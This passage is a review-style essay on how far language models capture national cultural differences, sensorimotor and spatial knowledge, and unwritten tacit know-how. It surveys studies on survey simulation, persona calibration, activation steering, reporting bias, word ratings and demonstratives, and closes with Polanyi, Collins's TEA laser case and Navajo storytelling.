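A model that plays a Jordanian may be reproducing what people write about Jordanians, and it may give much the same answer every time. Both problems could remain even if its average answer were right. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far simulated countries differ from one another:

CD = average over questions q and countries c of D(p_cq, p̄_q)

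Here p_cq is the distribution of country c's answers to question q, and p̄_q is the average of that distribution over all countries. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Dividing a model's CD by the human CD gives 100% if the model's answers differ across countries as much as real people's answers do.

The team simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models of up to 27 billion parameters. When the prompt gave only the country, differences between countries were 184% to 501% of the human level. When the prompt described a detailed persona, with a job, beliefs and habits, the differences shrank to between 14% and 59% of the human level. This shrinkage is partly an artefact, because the team drew the persona details from the same lists for every country.

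Much of the exaggeration could come from a lack of variety among each country's simulated respondents. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. A model might correctly identify the majority view in each country but have every simulated respondent give it. All of the first country's simulated respondents would then agree with the statement, and none of the second's would. By this measure, the difference between the countries would rise from about 0.007 to 0.31, more than 40 times the real difference.

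This may explain why Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite problem in larger models, whose estimates of average ratings varied too little between societies. Averages can be too close together even when the individual answers behind them hardly overlap. In 16 societies for which the researchers had translations, prompting in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model.

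The usual scores can miss such problems because models' other errors are so large. Chae and colleagues calculated the error of a simulation that ignored nationality and gave all six countries in their values survey the same pooled human answers. That error was only 9.3% of the typical model's.

The best reply to the objection is that country names describe people poorly. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built each persona from one real respondent's answers to some World Values Survey questions, such as how important God is to them. A model then answered other survey questions as that person, and the team averaged its answers over many personas from the same country. Across ten countries and several model families, including GPT-5.4, this usually predicted national averages better than naming the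 country did. Predictions improved most for countries with little training text, such as Ghana. Adding the respondent's nationality to the persona made only a modest difference.

The answers still varied less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore used an adjustment that keeps the average fixed:

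q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is that option's number on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. T is the temperature, and β restores the original average. With T fitted on other questions, the spread of answers came close to the human spread.

A model can give varied answers if someone supplies it with varied descriptions of people's values. This reply is weaker than it may seem, because those descriptions come from a survey, and the method can't help with people nobody has surveyed. Still, it counts against the idea that models can only produce national caricatures. Given a description of someone's values, they can infer, fairly well on average, what people like that think about something else.

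### Recognising a user's country without acting on it

People seldom state their nationality before asking a question. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use indirect cues. The researchers generated almost 5,000 English conversations with users from ten countries. One user might mention buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, then ask what temperature a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius for that user but in Fahrenheit for an American. Units make a good test because, unlike values, they are standard within most countries.

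After one cue, the models could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they almost always could. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. The gap mostly closed when the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, especially in larger models. This suggests the models knew the user's country and its units but often didn't connect the two. They might adapt even less in everyday use, because the study's ordinary prompt already asked for an answer that suited the user. But the only commercial model tested was the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stronger ones may do better.

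The models' defaults were only partly American. Without any cue, the models usually declined to guess the user's country, and those that did guess mostly chose the United States. They also gave prices in dollars, but they preferred metric units, which nearly everyone outside the United States uses. Miao and colleagues compared these defaults with word counts from large web corpora. "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the models' use of dollars. But metric and imperial units of size were about equally common, and imperial units of speed were more common than metric ones. Word frequency in the training text therefore can't explain the preference for metric units on its own.

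### Changing the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model as it processes text, rather than changing the text itself as a prompt does. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used this method on three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They first turned ten survey questions about values into 600 scenarios with two choices each. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan.

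They used half of the scenarios to find a direction in the model's hidden state. For each scenario, they ran the model once with the secular choice added to the text and once with the traditional choice, recording the hidden state at the same layer both times. They then averaged the differences:

v = (1/n) × Σ_i (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

Here a_i⁺ is the hidden state for scenario i with the secular choice, a_i⁻ is the one with the traditional choice, and n is the number of scenarios. The result, v, is called a steering vector. To steer the model on a new scenario, they added a multiple of v to its hidden state h:

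h′ = h + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards secular choices and a negative one towards traditional choices. The team found a second vector for survival and self-expression values in the same way. To measure the shift, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two choices before and after steering. They averaged these probabilities over the remaining 300 scenarios to place the model on the cultural map.

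Increasing α moved the model only up to about 0.5 or 0.6, after which it moved no further. Combining steering with a detailed description of a country's values brought the models closer, on average, to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method alone. But the vectors contain no information about any country. The team chose the α that brought the model nearest to the target country, so they needed to know that country's position in advance. It is also uncertain how well the scenarios measure the survey's values. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and matching scenarios, their answers to the two were significantly related for only six of the ten values.

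Steering the models towards secular values also moved them along the axis between survival and self-expression, and vice versa. The unintended shift was on average 72% to 81% as large as the intended one. These dimensions are correlated among countries as well (r = 0.47), so the models may have learned the connection from human writing. But a model that ties the two dimensions together will have trouble matching Americans, for example, who combine strong self-expression values with rather traditional views of religion and national pride. Adding the country description reduced the unintended shift from 72% to 53% in Llama but had less effect in the other two models.

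Steering also made the models somewhat less accurate on a general knowledge test. The largest drop was in Gemma, from 60.8% to 53.0%, when Dang and colleagues combined steering with the country description. The description alone lowered Gemma's accuracy to 56.2%.

### Written norms and local text

Models that reason step by step can also work from written norms. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025), models read a few survey questions on a topic, with the most common answers in a given country, and summarised them as norms. One norm was that Americans hold core religious beliefs about God, heaven and hell. The models used these norms to answer other questions on the same topic. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score across 18 countries from 65.55 to 68.24, where 100 means matching the majority answer every time. With the survey answers alone, it scored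 67.21. A model half the size gained only 0.44 points from the norms.

Wang and colleagues' comparison only weakly supports their conclusion that reasoning models make better use of norms. An ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gained almost as much from the same norms as the reasoning model did (2.30 points) and finished with a higher score (68.86). The team also trained the reasoning model to bring up norms unprompted, which added 1.35 points. Asked to answer as an American whether it would object to drug addicts as neighbours, the original model answered no, citing compassion. The retrained model cited American concerns about health and safety and gave the majority's answer, yes.

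Many countries are building their own models, but training on local text may not be enough to bring a model closer to local norms. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal and Sitaram, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, using nationally representative surveys and questions about everyday practices, and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian norms. On questions about values, an American respondent matched Indian opinion better than any of the Indian models did. Prompting and further training on regional material did not solve the problem and sometimes damaged the model's existing knowledge.

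Earlier evidence was more encouraging. The review *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which linked cultural alignment to pretraining text, also found that models matched a culture more closely when prompted in its dominant language. The results may differ because of what the training text covers, since Hindi web pages may contain little about how Indians settle family disputes. Agarwal and Sitaram therefore call for text written by the communities themselves, but nobody has yet shown how much of it a model would need.

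### Judging an interpretation by its support

All these studies of values score a model against an average, a distribution or a majority answer from a survey. Such scoring makes little sense for tasks that can have several right answers, such as explaining an allusion or an ironic proverb. Hershcovich and colleagues propose judging a model on these tasks by how well it supports its interpretation.

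Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which the elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem, the heavenly city of the Bible. Readers may see the comparison as a hint of her approaching death or as gentle comedy about a practical woman inspecting heaven, and the story supports both readings.

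Literary scholars would separately judge whether the model's answer contains errors such as invented evidence, how well the evidence supports the reading, and how plausible they find that reading. A scholar who prefers the comic reading could then still give a high mark to a careful argument for the other one. The scholars would also challenge the model, which should revise weak claims but defend sound ones, because a model that gives way to every objection hasn't understood the text either.

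A stereotype could score well on a survey question by matching the majority answer, but it would do badly here unless the text supported it. However, expert judgements are expensive, a model may have memorised published commentary on famous works, and scholars share conventions that can exclude other voices. The method also depends on experts who disagree about a reading being able to agree on how well someone has argued for it, which Hershcovich and colleagues have not yet tested.

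### Should a model match the local majority?

Most methods in this section assume that a model should move closer to a country's typical answers. One reason to want this is that the model's default answers aren't neutral. Tao and colleagues worry that people who write with a model's help may express more trust in strangers or more support for gender equality than they feel, and so misrepresent themselves. Someone in Amman who wants advice about a quarrel with her father also has good reason to want advice that would work there.

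But Amman's residents don't agree with one another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people's preferences with the default responses of 21 models. Preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' responses mostly expressed secular and self-expression values, though some models gave more traditional responses in Hindi. A model that adopted each country's majority view would replace one narrow default with many and still fail people in the minority. Some majorities also reject other people's rights, which is the concern behind Zhou and colleagues' human rights study. And a model that guesses a user's values from a name or a shop will often be wrong about migrants and people with two cultures. Miao and colleagues studied units partly because personalising answers by culture can reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers.

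The disagreement becomes smaller once the purpose of the answer is clear. A simulated survey should reproduce the whole range of opinion, including minority views. For units, currency and forms of address, a model should nearly always follow local convention. The majority view is a much worse guide when a woman asks whether to leave her marriage. A model can describe how her family and neighbours are likely to react, and how they may disagree, without adopting the majority's view as its own advice.

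## What does text convey about the senses, the body and space?

A model can adopt a standpoint only as far as someone has put it into words. People learn much of what they know about lemons by tasting them, about staircases by climbing them and about crowded buses by being pushed, and they have little reason to write it down. Psychologists use the term sensorimotor knowledge for knowing how things look, sound, smell and feel, and how the body acts on them. More text from Nigeria or Japan wouldn't obviously supply this knowledge, because writers everywhere leave it out.

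### Does meaning need a body?

According to embodied theories of cognition, people understand a word such as "kick" partly by re-creating the experience of kicking. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, a study of blind and sighted people, describes a radical version in which understanding depends entirely on such re-creations and language plays only a marginal role. If embodied theories are right, a model trained only on text lacks grounding, a link between words and the world through perception or action. If the mind instead converts sensory input into a language-like code, as amodal theories propose, text may already carry much of what perception teaches.

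Brain research gives some support to the embodied view. Reading about actions activates the motor cortex, which controls movement, and reading about colour activates visual areas. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes the objection that most of this evidence is correlational, so the activity might accompany understanding without contributing to it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite better evidence from brain damage, where lesions of the motor cortex impair people's ability to process action words. Many researchers now accept that both experience and language contribute to understanding, which leaves open how much text alone can supply.

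Experiments on models can answer only part of this question, because they compare a model's answers with people's. A model could match everything people say about lemons without experiencing anything like their taste.

### What people born blind know about colour

Studies of people born blind test how much language can teach someone about things they have never perceived. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people understand colour more deeply than philosophers since John Locke have supposed. Those philosophers thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow, but only as an arbitrary fact. According to the US National Eye Institute's summary of the study (2021), people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Many also know that red is closer to orange than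 to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts.

People can pick up some of this from language without anyone teaching it. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, studied associations such as red with hot and blue with cold, which many people born blind share. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. In its simplest form, their method places a colour on a scale from cold to hot like this:

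score(red) = e_red · (e_hot − e_cold)

Here e is the list of numbers that represents a word, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. "Red" scores higher than "blue" if writers use "red" more similarly to "hot". The associations were present in the statistics of language, where a blind listener or a language model could learn them.

But blind people's knowledge of appearances has gaps. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows. In another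 study it describes, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

Some differences don't appear in what people say about a word's meaning. Blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. But *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind adults' brains respond to "rainbow" differently from both an abstract word such as "freedom" and a word for something they can perceive, such as "rain". *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025) also found that blind and sighted people differed in their gestures and in the features they listed for concepts.

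Blind people are an imperfect stand-in for language models. They can feel a lemon, hear rain and walk through a room, so they can relate words about sight to their other experience. Their knowledge of colour therefore shows what language can add to the other senses, which may be more than language can convey alone. A text-only model has no sensory experience, but it has far more text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

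Language may also be a poor source of some facts, as Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. For example, sighted people seldom need to tell one another that a crow is black.

### Why writers leave out the obvious

Writers tend to mention the unusual and leave out the obvious, a tendency that researchers call reporting bias. Its effect on a corpus depends on how common a property is and how often people mention it:

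t(y) = p(y) × m(y) / Σ_z p(z) × m(z)

For bananas, p(y) is the share that have colour y, and m(y) is the chance that a writer mentions the colour when it is y. The result, t(y), is the share of colour mentions that name y. Suppose 95% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 5% are green, and writers mention the colour 1% of the time for yellow bananas and 50% of the time for green ones. Then 72% of the bananas with a stated colour are green. In pretraining, a model learns to match the frequencies in its text, so a model that learned only from these mentions would predict green as the most likely colour of a banana.

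*The World of an Octopus* (2021) looked for this bias in large text collections by counting phrases in which a colour comes before an object. Writers were less likely to mention colour for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

Larger models partly overcome the problem. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did much better than smaller models and followed human judgements more closely. They had apparently learned more than which words occur side by side. A large corpus also contains indirect evidence of colour, such as a recipe instruction to wait until the bananas turn yellow.

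Typical colour is an easy case, though, because someone has stated it somewhere. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines the captions used to train vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Caption writers tend to leave out where things are, how many there are, what is absent and what happened before or after. Someone may write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. The paper argues that caption writers need a reason to include these details, such as an instruction to focus on the cat. It also suggests that adding more captions of the usual kind is unlikely to solve the problem.

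### From pleasantness to leg movements

Xu and colleagues tested how well models match people on different kinds of features, using human ratings of English words from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five body parts. About 4,442 words were in both surveys.

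The team gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's PaLM and Gemini. A model kept replying that it had no body, so they had to change one instruction to ask how much human beings, rather than "you", experience a flower by smelling it.

People also disagree about such ratings, so the team compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely pairs of people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which the team found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

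| Model | Non-sensorimotor scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is the hardest. People may write about it less, which would be another case of reporting bias, or understanding it may depend more on having a body.

The paper's title is too strong a claim about GPT-4, whose ratings for vision, touch and hand movements agreed with individual people's ratings slightly better than those people agreed with one another. This is a fairly easy standard to meet, because the average of everyone's ratings usually agrees with a person better than another person does. Still, GPT-4 reproduced a good deal of what people say about their senses.

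The team also compared how words relate to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, for example, but taste puts "pasta" closer to "noodles". For every pair of words i and j, they calculated a distance from the ratings r on all the scales k of one kind:

d(i, j) = √( Σ_k (r_ik − r_jk)² )

They then correlated each model's distances with those of each person. For the OpenAI models, the match was slightly worse for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales (by 0.13 standard deviations) but much worse for movement (by 1.87). For the Google models, it was already much worse for the senses (by 2.46) and not significantly different for movement. The steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features therefore fits the overall pattern better than it fits either company's models.

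GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. To test whether images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 scales was related to vision in the human ratings. Ease of picturing something, for example, was more closely related to vision than taste was. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains. For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the figure was 26%.

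These gains may have other causes, because GPT-4 and Gemini also differed from the older models in their text, size and training methods. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. A later result also gives reason to doubt that images help much. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which accepts images, on the same kind of ratings. Of the 11 sensory and motor scales, it did worst on vision, where its correlation with people's ratings was −0.08.

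Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini on human ratings of English words. On words outside the training set, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised the correlation for English words to 0.58 and also improved the model's match with people on movement. The model learned from numbers that people had written down, without any sensations, so written data can convey much of this knowledge if someone collects it.

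The model may also have learned how people use rating scales. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less. For touch, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on questions and answers, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings.

### Do pictures help?

Comparing a text model with a vision-language model built from it is a cleaner way to test the effect of images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using four pairs of models and 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions. They asked, for example, whether frying or steaming fish is louder, which fruit has the roughest skin, and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

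| Text model and its vision-language version | Text model | With images | Gain on visual questions | Gain on other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.6 | 38.3% | 41.6% | 2.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, LLaVA-1.6 | 43.0% | 45.6% | 4.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Qwen2 7B, Qwen2-VL | 49.4% | 51.0% | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen2 72B, Qwen2-VL | 62.3% | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |

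The average gain was 2.3 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage, but all four pairs improved, so images may help a little. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, because the smaller Qwen2 text model had not been trained to follow instructions and its vision-language version had. Compared with the instruction-trained text model, which scored 47.8%, the vision-language model's gain is 3.2 points instead of 1.6.

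In a separate test, Yang and colleagues checked whether models represent a sensory word as more similar to its synonym than to its opposite. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, had the highest score on visual words, at 75%. But BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the highest score overall. Some errors came from similar spellings. For instance, most models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

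In the multiple-choice test, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for a group of graduate students. The model has never touched or tasted anything, but it did slightly better than the students on hearing, touch, taste and smell (92% against 88%), so text evidently conveys many comparisons of this kind. Its whole deficit came from the visual questions (60% against 85%).

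Most of the hardest visual questions were about space. In one, a 3 is cut in half horizontally, and the task is to say which way the opening of the bottom half faces. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose up. Few people have written down the answer to such a question, so a model has to work it out from the shape, and it gets little practice from captions that leave out "left" and "above". When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on some of their questions, its overall accuracy on the rest rose from 58% to 79%. On the three most spatial groups of questions, however, it reached only 67%, compared with 91% for people.

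The leading models in this study date from 2024. Newer ones reason at greater length before answering and may do much better on these questions. The comparison between pairs is also consistent with the ratings Xu and colleagues collected. Knowing that people experience a flower mainly by seeing it is a different ability from imagining how a shape looks after it is rotated, and images could improve one without the other.

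### Rating a word and saying what comes to mind

A rating task specifies which feature a model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also tested what 21 models mention when the prompt doesn't name a feature. It used abstract words such as "justice". People can't see or touch what these words refer to, but the words may still remind them of experiences. "Art", for example, might bring to mind a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

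In the first experiment, models listed four properties or situations for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, emotions and other internal states, social content, and associations with other words. Chlapanis and colleagues then compared the models with people using

r = ¼ × Σ_k corr( m_wk, h_wk )

Here m_wk is the share of a model's answers to word w that belong to category k, and h_wk is the same share for people. The score is the correlation between these shares across all the words, averaged over the four categories. A model gets a high score if it mentions feelings for the same words as people do, not just equally often overall. A second experiment used different words and categories. In a third, the models rated nouns on 14 named features, such as colour, emotion and movement.

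| Task | Words | Best model | Human ceiling | Do larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 293 | 0.37 | about 0.97 | no |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 236 | 0.33 | about 0.91 | no |
| Rating named features | 751 | 0.76 | about 0.89 | yes |

In the first experiment, the models gave more associations with other words than people did, and mentioned fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, but often for different words.

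The contrast between listing and rating suggests that models have much of this knowledge but don't use it as people do unless someone asks for it. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap in models that could identify a user's country but didn't adapt their units to it. A model may therefore score low on free answers despite having the knowledge, and high-scoring ratings don't show that it will use the knowledge when it writes about justice or grief.

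Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two small Gemma models and found patterns that correlated with human ratings on most of the features, typically at 0.6 to 0.8. Strengthening a pattern linked to social content made one of the models list more social properties, which supports the idea that the information is present. However, some of the patterns also responded to unrelated words.

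The human ceiling exaggerates the gap between models and people because it estimates how well the averages of two groups of people would agree. Each model resembles one respondent more than a group, even though it answered ten times, and one person's four answers would match a group's average far less well than another group's average would. In the first experiment, people also answered about German words while the models received English translations, so some of the difference could come from language or culture. But the models' answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's, which random variation wouldn't produce.

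Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the gap to training that predicts words from other words, and doubt that more text will close it. Post-training could also contribute, since an assistant that has learned to explain terms may respond to the word "justice" with something close to a dictionary entry.

### "This" and "that" in English and Chinese

The meaning of "this" and "that" depends on where the speaker's body is, and how people use the two words varies with language and culture. Children learn to use such words between the ages of two and three, but writers rarely state the positions that give them their meaning.

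Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, collected 6,400 answers from 320 native speakers of English and Chinese. In one question, you are Ava, standing at one end of a long table with Irie at the other. There is a plate of fruit near each of you and a third in the middle. You say, "Eat that plate of fruit." Someone does, and you have to say which plates still have fruit. If "that" means the plate far from the speaker, the plates near you and in the middle still do. In other versions, you say "this" or Irie is the speaker.

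Wang and colleagues measured how consistently people treated pairs of questions as opposites or equivalents with a symmetry index:

SI = ( |A₁ − B₂| + |B₁ − A₂| ) / ( A₁ + A₂ + B₁ + B₂ )

A and B are two versions of the question. Subscript 1 marks the number of answers that leave your plate and the middle one, and subscript 2 the number that leave Irie's plate and the middle one. The index is 0 when the two versions receive exactly mirrored answers. When you were the speaker, switching from "this" to "that" gave an index of 0.03 for English speakers and 0.35 for Chinese speakers. Keeping "this" but making Irie the speaker gave 0.17 for English speakers and 0.01 for Chinese speakers.

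English speakers therefore distinguished "this" from "that" clearly but had more trouble taking Irie's position, and about a third of them kept answering from their own. Chinese speakers switched positions easily but were almost evenly divided about which plate "that" (那) meant.

The table gives the percentage of answers that fit the simple rule that "this" is near the speaker and "that" is far away. The first figure in each cell is for English and the second for Chinese.

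| Respondent | You say "this" | You say "that" | Irie says "this" | Irie says "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5 / 84.5 | 81.5 / 52 | 62.5 / 86 | 64 / 53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 / 80 | 30 / 24 | 60 / 70 | 30 / 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 / 0 | 34 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 24 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 / 48 | 10 / 10 | 36 / 36 | 16 / 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

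None of the five models reliably reproduced the English or the Chinese pattern. GPT-5.1 scored close to people on "this" but not on "that". When Irie became the speaker, the model's score for "this" fell by 12 points in English, much as English speakers' scores did. It also fell by 10 points in Chinese, although Chinese speakers had no such difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may reason in an English-oriented way even when they answer in Chinese.

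The conclusion that models don't understand the contrast between near and far is too strong, at least for GPT-5.1. The model almost never chose the opposite plate, which people did quite often. Most of its errors were "all of the above" answers, even though someone had already emptied one plate. The format may have encouraged this, because models had to reply with "The answer is" followed by the four option numbers, which doesn't make clear that they could choose two. If they could choose only one, "all of the above" was the only option that covered both remaining plates.

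Gemini often named just one of the two remaining plates. If those answers also count as correct, its English scores rise to 64% for "this" and 58% for "that" when you are the speaker. They are 40% and 38% when Irie is the speaker. The Chinese scores are within six points of these, so Gemini's main difficulty in both languages was taking another person's position.

Claude's answers differed greatly between the two languages, though not in the way people's did. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models show no cultural differences. Adding "of mine" or "of yours" to the request helped. In English, it raised Claude's score for "that" from 34% to 80% when you were the speaker. The added words gave the model a relationship it would otherwise have had to infer from the scene.

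The human figures in the table also come from only 40 speakers of each language, because each of the 320 participants saw just one type of wording. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to communication styles, because Chinese conversation relies more on shared context. But Chinese speakers may just use 那 more loosely than English speakers use "that", in which case the difference would reflect the two words more than the two cultures.

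### Video, touch and robots

Video can show what happens when someone turns, lifts or drops an object, which captioned photographs can't. A robot's records can also link camera images to motor movements. Yang and colleagues recommend training on video, touch sensors and motion capture, and having models explore real or simulated environments. Wang and colleagues suggest 3D simulations that could give a model views of a table from both ends. Neither group tested these ideas.

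There is little direct evidence so far that such data makes a model's concepts more human. Gemini was trained on video as well as still images, yet it matched people less well than GPT-4 did in the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, and its gains over PaLM were less closely related to vision. But the two companies' models differ too much for this to be strong evidence against the value of video.

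Xu and colleagues also mention RT-2, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, but only as a promising direction. Such a model might acquire bodily skill without getting better at describing that skill. Researchers could check whether robot data changes how a model interprets words by training two copies of the same model, one with the data and one without, and then testing both copies on the word ratings and the questions about Ava's table.

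## Can know-how that nobody wrote down reach a model?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. People can recognise a friend in a crowd, for example, but hardly anyone can explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used this example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to show that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi thought that such knowledge can sometimes be shared. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recall his example of a police kit that a witness uses to build a likeness by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline. The witness can convey the face this way only because she can match each drawing against her memory, and she can't say how she does that. Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, since people need unstated skill to apply what they read.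 A model that has only text must infer that skill from other text or do without it.

### Why know-how stays unwritten

Scholars disagree about whether tacit knowledge can become explicit, partly because they use "tacit" to mean different things. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three of these meanings in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

| Kind | Why it is unwritten | Example | Can it become explicit? |
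|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has needed, wanted or thought to write it down | A trick known in one workshop | Yes |
| Somatic | It lies in the workings of the body | Balancing on a bicycle | A machine can reproduce it |
| Collective | It lies in a community's changing practice | Cycling in a city's traffic | Not in the foreseeable future |

Physicists can write down the equations for balancing on a bicycle, and an engineer can use them to build a robot that rides one, but knowing the equations won't teach a child to balance. Cycling in traffic also requires a sense of who gives way to whom, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi and changes over time. More text could in principle supply all the relational knowledge, the kind people could write down but haven't. It is much less clear how much text could help with bodily knowledge, such as how to balance, or social knowledge,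 such as how to ride in traffic.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In the early 1970s, several laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a new device that sends a high-voltage pulse through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Articles and circuit diagrams were available. Collins interviewed the physicists and reported in "The TEA Set" (1974) that nobody had got the laser working from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Advice from someone who knew the literature but had never built the laser wasn't enough.

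Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one of the obstacles. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, connected by a lead to the upper of two electrodes. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand this heavy part on the bench, and the laser would fail. Groups in touch with a successful laboratory copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode.

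The frame worked because it kept the lead short. A wire's inductance, L, limits how fast the current through it can change:

rate of change of current = V / L

Here V is the voltage across the wire. Doubling the length of a wire roughly doubles its inductance, so the current rises about half as fast, which mattered because this laser needed a very fast pulse. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be. Physicists could copy the frame without understanding any of this, and the role of inductance became widely known only later.

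A model trained on the articles available at the time would have lacked the same information as the physicists who only read them, but a model trained today can learn it from Collins's books. Collins and Thorne conclude that relational knowledge tends to reach the written record eventually, but that researchers keep producing more of it, so the record is always behind. The case involves only a few laboratories and doesn't prove that patient trial and error could never have made up for the missing detail.

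### What a transcript leaves out

Physicists at least have careers that reward publishing. Many communities pass on history, law, medicine and crafts through speech and example, and have no comparable reason to write them down. Transcribing speech could preserve some of this knowledge, but a transcript can lose much of what made the words meaningful.

The American folklorist Barre Toelken recorded a Navajo storyteller named Yellowman, many of whose stories were about Coyote, who behaves badly and suffers for it. In a 1969 article, Toelken explained that much of the meaning lay in Yellowman's delivery and his listeners' responses. The children often laughed, but Yellowman said the stories weren't funny. The children were laughing at how Coyote behaved, and Yellowman believed that hearing the stories would help them grow up to be good people. A reader who has only the plot could easily miss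 this moral purpose and think the stories were just meant to entertain.

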